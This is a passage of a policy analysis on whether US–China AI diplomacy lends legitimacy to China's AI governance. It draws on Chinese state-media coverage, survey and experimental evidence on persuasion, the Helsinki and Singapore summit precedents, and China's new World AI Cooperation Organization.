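Foreign Minister Wang Yi was more ambitious on 23 October. He told two American visitors, the Asia Society's John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together. He wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Kratsios had ruled this out a month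 before. It also fits awkwardly with Guo's insistence on the UN, although Beijing could argue that the two largest AI powers should agree first and then take their agreement to other countries.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. She answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. Xi's initiative contains the same complaint. Beijing evidently still felt excluded after three years of AI diplomacy.

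### How state media covered the talks

Before Trump's visit in May, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, named AI safety as a challenge shared by China and the United States, alongside climate change, according to AI Safety China. On 1 June it published a commentary calling AI a "new frontier" for cooperation. Tian, in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, considered the commentary one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of how AI fits into the relationship. The "Iron Curtain" in the headline refers to the commentary's warning against dividing the world into rival technological camps. Trivium China, a research firm, also noticed the warning tone and titled its note on the commentary *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

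Three weeks later, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that, despite the two presidents' agreement to hold talks, American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". Fu Cong had made a similar argument in 2024, when he quoted the UN resolution against American investment restrictions. In both cases Beijing treated what the United States had agreed to as a promise Washington was breaking, which is a more practical use of it than as a sign of American approval.

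Other articles made the case for cooperation in general terms. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Xiao Junyong's *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) warned that AI was moving into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making. China Daily's *Shared responsibilities* (2026) presented collaboration as a path to mutual benefit and global security. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) cited a poll in which 93% of American chief executives considered AI's safety threats real, and argued that no country could deal with them alone. After the September summit, Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asked whether the "leading technological powers" could compete without one dominating the other.

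Some Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the 28 countries that had just joined China in AI partnerships in Shanghai. Like Global Times' coverage of Bletchley, they portrayed China as agreeing to a meeting that the other side needed.

### Shenzhen

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that it had harmful elements needing careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had told Trump much the same at the White House in September, when he also proposed working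 together to prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Always under human control'*.

The contrast made Xi look good, at least to people who worry about AI. But half of it came from Trump's own statements, and he had made similar ones before without any bilateral meeting. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) included no Chinese comment and reported his speech alongside the UN secretary-general's warning that AI agents were "going rogue" and the Brazilian president's call for regulation.

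Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, has one sentence on AI, after those on trade and on drugs, migration and fraud. The readout does not mention the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described on television the next day, although Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include it. It also does not mention chips. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

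Xinhua's English version of the readout includes no remarks by Trump on AI, although EconoTimes reports that in the Foreign Ministry's account he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Beijing might have been expected to publicize that call, since an American president asking China for help with the most important technology of the day would be excellent evidence of its standing. The Xinhua version does include Trump's statement that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. Short readouts have to omit things, and this selection suggests that Beijing ranked recognition over AI well below recognition over Taiwan.

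### The Geneva talks in 2024

Beijing had been more combative in Geneva, where its delegation protested against American export controls, and the press coverage took the same line. In the China Daily report *Talks open window for cooperation*, Xu and Yang (2024) quoted Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who said that the talks between "the two leading AI powers" showed "the responsible roles both nations can play". He also objected at length to the export controls and to a new bill in Congress that would have extended them from chips to AI systems.

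The same article contains the clearest hint in any of this coverage that the talks could validate China's model. It describes the dialogue as a platform on which the two countries could "draw on each other's governance experiences". Zhu thought that they could improve their regulations together and "offer guidance to other countries", and gave deepfakes and misinformation as examples of problems to solve. Chinese standards use "false and harmful information" as a category for censorship, so if the American government learned from China's handling of misinformation, it would be treating at least some of China's content rules as worth copying. But Zhu is an academic describing what the talks might become, and the American side never accepted this description.

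According to Geopolitechs, Beijing seems to have seen the meeting mainly as a "cooperation pillar" that would help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had. Guo's answer in September 2026 suggests that this has not changed. This view would explain why Chinese scholars speak well of a meeting that produced so little. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, credits the Geneva meeting with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments, though they had not officially discussed it for two years when he wrote.

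### Which claims are common?

Sixteen Chinese statements and state-media articles on the US–China AI talks, published between May 2024 and November 2026, give a rough idea of what Beijing claims most often. They were found through nine keyword searches, mostly in English, except for a few statements already known to be important. The collection is so neither complete nor representative, and it leans heavily towards what Beijing tells foreigners. The count of claims in the longer commentaries is based on headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, so it may miss claims made further down. Some texts make more than one claim and others make none.

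| Claim | Number of texts | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| China is the equal of the United States | 8 | "Two leading AI powers"; "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |
| China is responsible | 5 | A duty that the two countries share |
| American technology controls are wrong | 1 directly, 4 in general terms | Complaints about "barriers", exclusive circles and containment |
| China's domestic rules are right | None directly, 2 hints | "Chinese solutions"; "governance experiences" |

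Beijing's most common claim is equality, which concerns its standing relative to Washington. The claim of responsibility comes closer to validating China's model of AI governance, but four of the five texts apply it to both countries, so Beijing is vouching for Washington as much as for itself. Only Guo's answer of 28 September called China responsible without saying the same of the United States.

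The only direct attack on export controls in these texts dates from 2024. Their complaints became vaguer in 2026, perhaps because Beijing wanted the talks to go ahead. Chinese officials still raised the subject elsewhere. Xiao Qian (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that when Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

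None of the sixteen texts presents the talks as American approval of how China regulates AI. Beijing may not see them that way, or it may expect Washington to contradict such a claim immediately. Chinese-language coverage for domestic readers could also make bolder claims. Even when they aren't covering the talks, state media tend to base China's authority on its technology. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long Global Times article, has a section on building a foundation for governance "through strength at home" that opens with Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, rather than a regulation.

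### Chinese misgivings about the talks

Many people in China doubt that the talks are good for the country. The most common suspicion, which Yuyuan Tantian voiced before the September summit, is that AI safety will become another excuse for holding China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) connects this suspicion to Xi's words in July, when he asked for AI to stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington had already cited national security to justify its blacklists and export controls. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for tighter regulation of the most advanced AI, Chinese state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage.

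Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in Track II meetings, describes a historical version of this suspicion. Some Chinese observers believe that the United States negotiates limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On this view, an American offer to talk is mainly a sign that China is catching up.

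Many Chinese experts at these meetings also object that Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety. They think China has already built a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance, while the United States has no basic federal framework. Some add that a government really afraid of advanced AI would begin by regulating its own companies. Americans reply that California has a law on advanced AI and that federal consumer protection and cybersecurity rules already apply.

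This comes much closer than any official statement to claiming that China's rules are right. The experts' idea of AI safety includes registering models and checking their content, so the system they are proud of is partly censorship. But they use it to challenge American leadership, and do not cite the talks as proof of American approval. The author does recall that participants on each side were willing to acknowledge things worth learning from the other. That is mild validation, given in private by people who do not speak for their governments.

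Some Chinese experts also fear that joint testing would let American intelligence agencies study China's best models, because checking whether an AI system is safe can require access to its training data, code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Others doubt that American promises would last. Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement, and might then use China's concessions as evidence that it had failed to comply.

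Finally, some analysts worry that the talks could damage China's reputation. If Beijing moves too quickly towards a "G2", in which two powers settle global AI questions between themselves, it may find it harder to speak for developing countries and for the UN. The talks may not improve China's image everywhere, as the legitimacy objection assumes. In Africa or Latin America, they could make China look like another great power making decisions for other countries. Guo's answer in September, with its emphasis on the UN, looks like an attempt to avoid that impression.

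Beijing has also said less about the talks than it could have. In early September, Xiao Qian complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives for them, and that the United States was therefore shaping much of the international narrative. If Beijing wanted the dialogue mainly for publicity, it probably would not have left Washington to explain what the talks were about.

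## Does this kind of recognition change what people think of a government?

Beijing has rarely presented its AI talks with Washington as US approval of its AI rules, but people who hear about the talks could still see them that way. The third of the legitimacy objection's six steps is that some audience does so, and the fourth is that this audience then behaves differently. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for AI talks, but researchers have studied Chinese propaganda, presidential visits and public trust in the governments that regulate AI. Critics also made much the same objection to two earlier meetings, in Helsinki in 1975 and in Singapore in 2018.

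### Can foreigners come to prefer China's system?

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in 19 countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Canada. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, and five colleagues randomly assigned 6,276 people to four groups. One group watched two videos from Chinese state media, another watched two from American government media, a third watched one of each, and the last watched nature films. Everyone then chose between the Chinese and American political and economic models.

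*China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), an article in The Diplomat by a member of the team, reports that 54% of people who watched the Chinese videos preferred China's political model, compared with 16% of those who watched nature films. For China's economic model, the figures were 58% and 30%. People who watched one Chinese and one American video still moved towards China, with 32% preferring its political model and 40% its economic model. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that the American videos alone raised support for the American political model by only 8 percentage points.

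These effects are large and make it hard to assume that foreigners will always dislike one-party rule. But many participants knew very little about China. In the group that watched nature films, 43% thought China had a democratic political system and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. People who know so little may change their minds easily, in either direction. The percentages may also exaggerate the shift, because a modest change in average opinion can move many people across the midpoint of a scale. On average, participants went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

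The Chinese videos were about results, such as falling poverty, new infrastructure and the early response to COVID-19. Mattingly and colleagues concluded that China persuades foreigners by promoting its growth and competence. They did not test whether news of a meeting with American officials would work similarly. It might, if Beijing used the meeting as evidence that it governs AI well, but that message would differ from those in the experiment.

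Mattingly and one of the same colleagues later got a much worse result for Chinese state media. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and asked about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included Chinese state media, others included pro-China influencers, and the rest had neither. Most participants could skip any video, as on the real app. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised a viewer's opinion of China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05.

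Americans are probably harder to persuade than the average person in the 19 countries. The content also differed, since the TikTok clips included attacks on the United States. Two of the videos that seemed to hurt China's image most showed its Foreign Ministry criticising American policy. The ministry's spokespeople also make many of Beijing's public claims about the AI talks, so those claims may not persuade many Americans.

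Incerti and colleagues also tested behaviour, which bears on step 4. They invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen killings and condemned the Chinese government. Neither kind of video changed how many people signed. Signing a petition is very different from choosing a country's AI rules, but the result suggests that people who think better of China won't necessarily stop criticising it.

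Neither experiment shows how many people see such messages in ordinary life. Participants in the 19-country study had to watch what the researchers gave them, and Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people most easily persuaded by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN were the least likely to choose to watch it. Few people follow diplomatic talks on AI, but those who do will often read about them in their own country's newspapers, which they may trust more than CGTN. The effect per reader could be larger than the propaganda experiments suggest.

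### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked the survey question that comes closest to measuring validation. In 2025 it asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 27% across these countries trusted China, 37% trusted the United States and 53% trusted the EU. Trust in China was as low as 13% in the United States and 7% in Japan. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it.

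When Pew asked again in 2026, a median of 43% of people in seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China's state broadcaster promoted the result under the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (CGTN, 2026). The 2026 median for China is 16 points higher than the 2025 one, but the two cover different sets of countries, so the difference doesn't show that trust rose by that much.

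Pew interviewed people between February and June 2026, months before officials held their first exchange in September. Most of this trust therefore predates the new dialogue, although earlier events such as the Bletchley summit could have contributed to it.

China's general reputation improved over the same period. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew interviews with 45,658 people in 37 countries. The last interviews took place on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. A median of 51% had a favourable view of China. In Spain the figure was 54%, up 17 points in a year. People in 25 countries saw China more positively than the United States, which Silver and colleagues attribute mainly to worsening opinions of America. China can evidently gain considerable goodwill without an AI dialogue.

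Many people who like China still disapprove of how it treats its citizens. Across the 37 countries, a median of 59% said the Chinese government does not respect its people's personal freedoms, and 26% said it does. Only 19% of Spaniards said it does, despite their warmer view of the country.

The results are different in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, where people trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or the EU. Most people in each place also believed that the Chinese government respects personal freedoms, from 58% in the West Bank and East Jerusalem to 79% in Pakistan. Some may not know about China's censorship, and others may not mind it. A sign of American respect for China would meet less resistance there than in Spain, so step 3 is most plausible in these places.

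Pew's 2025 survey also suggests that talks might raise trust in China's AI rules, even among people who haven't read them, by improving China's general image. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view. However, the survey can't show that one attitude causes the other, and Pew asked only whether China would regulate AI "effectively", so a critic of the Chinese government could answer yes while objecting to its rules.

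Other polls show that people can regard China as an AI superpower without trusting it or approving of its rules. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Public First survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust. In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A year earlier, barely one in eight Americans had trusted China to regulate AI.

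### Do meetings with an American president help a leader at home?

The best statistical evidence that diplomatic recognition has political effects concerns leaders' survival in office. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, studied meetings between American presidents and foreign leaders from 1960 to 2013, in the United States or in the leader's country. Their main analysis uses 6,023 yearly records of 1,156 leaders. A leader who had such a meeting was 51% to 70% less likely to lose office, depending on the type of meeting and the statistical model.

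Malis and Smith explain this as a signal to the leader's opponents. A president's time is scarce, and what he wants from a meeting usually depends on the other leader staying in power. Potential coup plotters or rival politicians therefore take the meeting as evidence that Washington, with its large intelligence services, expects the leader to last, and they become less willing to risk a challenge.

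Part of the effect is selection, because presidents prefer to meet leaders who are already secure. Malis and Smith controlled for economic growth, elections, unrest, trade and American aid, among other things, but a president may know of a leader's strengths that do not appear in any dataset. Leaders who met the president would then stay in power longer even if their opponents ignored the meeting, and the statistics cannot fully separate that possibility from the meeting deterring opponents.

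One result of this research supports the critics of AI talks. Meetings most helped the leaders whose human rights record the United States criticised most, because their opponents did not expect such a meeting. Recognition helps a leader more when it comes from a government that criticises them, and the United States criticises China on AI.

But the opponents learn that the leader is likely to remain in power. This is standing rather than validation, because they don't have to think his laws are rightful. Xi also has less to gain than an insecure ruler. American and Chinese presidents meet often enough that another meeting reveals little about his position, and a dialogue between officials takes up far less of a president's time than a summit.

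Foreign governments also gave something in return for recognition. After a meeting, the foreign leader's government voted slightly more like the United States at the UN and bought roughly 3% to 6% more American goods. A later theoretical paper, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), models how leaders make concessions in exchange for public support from abroad. Both papers fit Larson and Shevchenko's suggestion that Washington could trade standing for better conduct, and they imply that giving standing away for nothing would be wasteful.

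Visits can also affect public opinion in the host country. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021) found that high-level visits, with their accompanying publicity such as press conferences and receptions, made people in the host country more likely to approve of the visiting leader's performance. Xi's state visit to Washington in September may therefore have improved some Americans' opinion of him. A meeting of AI specialists involves much less publicity, and approving of a leader is very different from approving of his government's chatbot rules.

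### How do Chinese citizens respond?

The Chinese government evidently believes that foreign approval is useful at home. Fang (2022), in *Praise from the International Community*, searched 31 major Chinese news outlets and found that they had cited 723 foreign experts from 67 countries praising China. This shows how often the outlets use foreign praise, but not whether it convinces their readers.

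Some experiments suggest that international success can improve people's view of their government. Tan, Steinberg and McDowell, in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, ran three survey experiments in China, each on a different part of Beijing's foreign economic strategy. They argue that winning a larger role in leading the world economy can raise public support for the government, and that trying and failing can lower it. An AI dialogue that made China look like a world leader could have a similar effect, and one that collapsed could embarrass Beijing. But the effect may be weaker, because economic leadership has more obvious benefits for ordinary people than a channel for AI incidents.

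Foreign disapproval can also help the government. Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, in July 2011 over Beijing's objections. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* uses the timing of that meeting as a natural experiment. Afterwards, Chinese people were significantly more likely to believe their country was democratic. The meeting, which was meant to support Beijing's critics, seems to have improved some citizens' opinion of their political system.

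Gruffydd-Jones, who studies how the public reacts to foreign criticism, points out that every experiment on such "shaming" gives people the news whether or not they would have chosen to read it. Experiments on foreign praise can have the same weakness, and in China censors also influence which news people see.

It would be fairly cheap to test the effect of AI talks directly. Researchers could show one group of people in Malaysia or Kenya a news report about the US–China dialogue, a second group the same report with an added American criticism of Chinese censorship, and a third group an unrelated story. They could then ask all three groups how important China is in AI and, separately, whether its AI rules are worth copying. The answers would show whether the talks affect standing, validation or neither, and whether open criticism makes a difference.

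### Helsinki, 1975

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. They came from the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all the rest of Europe. For two decades Soviet leaders had wanted a European security conference, mainly so that the West would accept the borders and the communist governments that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe.

The Final Act, a political agreement rather than a treaty, gave Moscow much of what it wanted. The signatories called one another's frontiers "inviolable", promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and recognised each state's right to choose its own political system and laws. Recognising that right came much closer to validation than anything in the US–China texts on AI.

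In return, the Soviet government accepted a principle on human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also accepted provisions on family reunification, travel and working conditions for foreign journalists. West Germany had insisted on a clause that allowed countries to change their borders peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible.

Critics at the time saw the agreement as a surrender. Ronald Reagan, who was about to run for president, said all Americans should be against it, and the exiled Soviet writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called it a betrayal of Eastern Europe. President Gerald Ford replied that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. West Germany had accepted the existing borders in separate treaties several years earlier, so Moscow already had some of the recognition the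 critics wanted to withhold.

Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, including the sections on human rights. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence that the Soviet government was breaking its promises and sent it to the other signatories. In Czechoslovakia, more than 200 people signed Charter 77, a declaration that asked the government to respect the Final Act and the UN human rights treaties it had ratified. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and Western diplomats raised abuses at follow-up meetings in Belgrade and Madrid.

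The Soviet authorities punished the dissidents for this. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by 1982 arrests had left the Moscow group with so few members that it disbanded.

Historians disagree about how much the agreement contributed to the end of communist rule. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights commitments gave opposition movements a shared cause and helped undermine the governments that had signed. Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), gave much of the credit to the network of activists and diplomats that grew up around the agreement. Stephen Kotkin was far more sceptical in *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with Jan Gross. He considered organised opposition very small everywhere except Poland and attributed the collapse mainly to the communist establishments' own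 failures, including their foreign debts.

Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) deals most directly with legitimacy. Morgan argues that Soviet leaders hoped the Helsinki conference would strengthen their position but signed a text based largely on Western principles. Even on this account, which is favourable to the West, Moscow gained recognition immediately, while its opponents waited more than a decade for their gains.

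### Singapore, 2018

Trump became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader when he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June 2018. They shook hands in front of a row of alternating American and North Korean flags, and North Korean state television later showed a long film of the trip. Nancy Pelosi, who led the Democrats in the House of Representatives, complained that Trump had raised North Korea to the level of the United States.

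Kim's standing did rise. He had met no foreign head of state between taking power in 2011 and March 2018, when he first met Xi, within weeks of Trump agreeing to see Kim. By the end of June 2019 he had met Xi five times and had also met the presidents of South Korea and Russia. Trump was only partly responsible, because South Korea's president was also pursuing talks with Kim.

The United States got less. In the joint statement, Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", without a timetable, a definition or inspections. North Korea had already stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, released three American prisoners and blown up tunnels at its nuclear test site. After the summit it handed over 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, as Kim's government had long demanded.

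A second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests that May and intercontinental missile tests in 2022, when it also passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. The pause in long-range tests lasted more than four years and had some value, but Kim kept his nuclear weapons.

The Singapore summit produced very little validation. No government began to treat North Korea's political system as a model, and the UN General Assembly condemned its human rights record again that December. But American criticism became quieter. The joint statement did not mention human rights, and Trump told an interviewer that Kim's people loved him. The Security Council had held a meeting on North Korean human rights every year from 2014 to 2017. In December 2019, when other members wanted to hold one again, Washington declined to support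 the request. That refusal is the best example in either case of step 4, a change in what a government does, and it required no change of belief, since American officials knew as much about North Korean prison camps as they had before.

### When did recognition help the authoritarian side?

The table compares both cases with the US–China AI dialogue as it stood in early December 2026.

| | Helsinki | Singapore | US–China AI dialogue |
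|---|---|---|---|
| Standing gained | Western acceptance of existing borders | First meeting with a US president | Treatment as one of two leading AI powers |
| Comment on domestic rules | Right to choose one's own system, but also human rights duties | None in the joint statement | None |
| What the other side received | Human rights commitments and easier travel | A vague promise, war remains and a continued pause in tests | A promise to talk, a channel for AI incidents and, by Bessent's account, an understanding on military decisions |
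| Follow-up | Regular public reviews | Two more meetings, no lasting process | Further exchanges, with few public details |

Recognition helped the authoritarian government most when it came early and in full, while the other side's benefits depended on that government's later good behaviour. Kim got his photograph with Trump on the first day, and Washington then had little left to offer that would not weaken sanctions or alliances. Moscow also got its recognition at once, but the Helsinki Final Act created public follow-up meetings at which other governments could embarrass it. The AI dialogue falls between these two cases. Washington can withhold further sessions if China does nothing in return, but if the sessions are private, outsiders will not know whether China has done anything.

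China also had much less standing to gain than North Korea did, because it was not isolated. Chinese officials who meet the US Treasury secretary to discuss AI already represent a country with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and an AI industry that other countries regard as one of the world's strongest. Malis and Smith's results support this, since the meetings that nobody expected had the largest effects.

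The Helsinki Accords were unusual because their human rights clauses gave citizens something to quote against their own governments. The US–China texts on AI contain nothing that citizens could use that way. A Chinese engineer might one day cite an agreed testing standard to argue for more caution at her company, but a channel for AI incidents could not help her defend a censored petition.

The American-led UN resolution of March 2024, which China co-sponsored and which includes a human rights clause, is a closer parallel. But it has no equivalent of the Belgrade and Madrid reviews, and China has no independent groups like Orlov's that could openly monitor compliance. Beijing also seems to have been more careful than Moscow about publicity, since Xinhua left the human rights clauses out of its report on the Chinese-led resolution that July.

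The AI talks look more like Singapore than Helsinki on criticism, since the White House did not repeat its Geneva complaint in the AI passage it published in September 2026. At Helsinki, Western governments wrote their objections into the agreement and raised them for years at the follow-up meetings, while still negotiating with Moscow about arms and trade.

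## Would refusing to talk deny Beijing this standing?

Refusing talks would deny China any standing it gains from them only if Beijing could not get much the same standing elsewhere, which is step 5 of the legitimacy objection. China gained considerable recognition during the two years when its AI dialogue with the United States held no sessions, and some of it came closer to validation than anything in the American texts.

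### An organisation founded without Washington

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). By then the US–China AI dialogue had gone 14 months without a session. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Xi Jinping promoted the plan at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

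For almost a year, no other government announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). No G7 member signed. Beijing had been recruiting members since long before Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, and those talks had not begun by the signing, though a critic could argue that the prospect of them encouraged some signatories.

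Xi opened the conference the next day and called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reported that he also said that over five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, supply 30 countries with an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and set up cooperation centres with blocs such as ASEAN and the African Union.

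Guterres, the head of the UN, told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He was treating principles written in Beijing as a reasonable basis for an international institution. This was more useful to Beijing than Bessent's remark about "two AI superpowers", which described only the size of China's industry. Guterres also said that a handful of countries must not govern AI, which applies to China as much as to the United States. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was less guarded and praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO.

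SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, has the fullest description of WAICO's founding agreement. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers, so a cautious government could attend without joining.

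Members commit themselves to the principles of the UN Charter and to respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". The commitment to sovereignty matters most here. Xi demanded respect for sovereignty in AI in his 2023 initiative, but the Bletchley Declaration and the Chinese-led UN resolution that Washington co-sponsored both left it out. Beijing got the principle, which partly validates its censorship at home, into an agreement on AI once it was dealing only with governments willing to join its own organisation. It did so without US involvement.

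According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities: training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Drafting guidelines, which Ma had put first in 2025, is not among them. But *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists "harmonizing technical standards" as one of WAICO's main functions. WAICO may therefore return to writing rules once its training courses have given it some influence.

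WAICO has not done much yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported. He still spoke of getting the organisation running. So far, Beijing has gained signatures and publicity from WAICO. Some of the publicity appeared in Botswana, which SESEC does not list as a member, when Botswana Daily News reprinted Xinhua's report as *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

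### Three routes for Chinese rules

WAICO mainly brings China standing, which is separate from the spread of Chinese rules. Wong and Fedasiuk identify three routes by which those rules can spread: international technical standards, regional agreements, and infrastructure that comes with rules attached. None of these requires American and Chinese diplomats to meet.

On the first route, Chinese organisations tried to lead 285 international technical standards in 2025, many more than in 2024, and China also submitted 505 proposals. Leading a standard usually means writing its first draft. Most such standards have nothing to do with politics, but AI safety tests could involve it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has published a safety benchmark that scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty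 and historical issues. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, the academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

If foreign laboratories adopted the political part of that benchmark, they would be accepting censorship as a measure of safety, which would clearly validate China's model. But they would probably leave that part out, since a Brazilian or Kenyan laboratory has little reason to test whether a chatbot follows Beijing's line on Taiwan. Either way, the academy issued its invitation at a UN event two months before the new US–China dialogue first met.

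Beijing's second route to this standing is through regional blocs. In September 2025 China and ASEAN agreed to launch the AI safety network and to remove barriers to the flow of their citizens' data across borders. They also agreed on a joint "AI Plus" plan, modelled on Beijing's domestic strategy for getting businesses and public services to use AI. A government could follow this industrial policy closely without compiling a list of banned keywords, so adopting it should not count as copying China's censorship.

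Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc, issued a declaration on AI cooperation, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The declaration lists nine countries, including Russia, Iran and Pakistan, and all nine also belong to WAICO. India, which joined the bloc in 2017, is not listed, and it had also declined to sponsor China's UN resolution in 2024. Beijing's regional agreements seem to involve many of the same governments, so each new one probably adds less to China's standing than the last.

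Wong and Fedasiuk think the third route matters most, and they describe it as a cycle in which exports of AI and exports of rules reinforce each other. Once a government has adopted China's rules along with its equipment, Chinese models can reach the market first because they already comply. Local programmers then learn on those models and build products on them, which gives local businesses a reason to oppose any later change.

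This mechanism is plausible, but much of their account concerns what could happen, and they treat data audits and algorithm registries abroad mostly as a future risk. The examples that come closest to adoption are in Southeast Asia, where China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and has worked on translating its technical standards as a reference for ASEAN. Joint standards might cover anything from file formats to forbidden topics, and only rules on forbidden topics would confirm the critics' fear.

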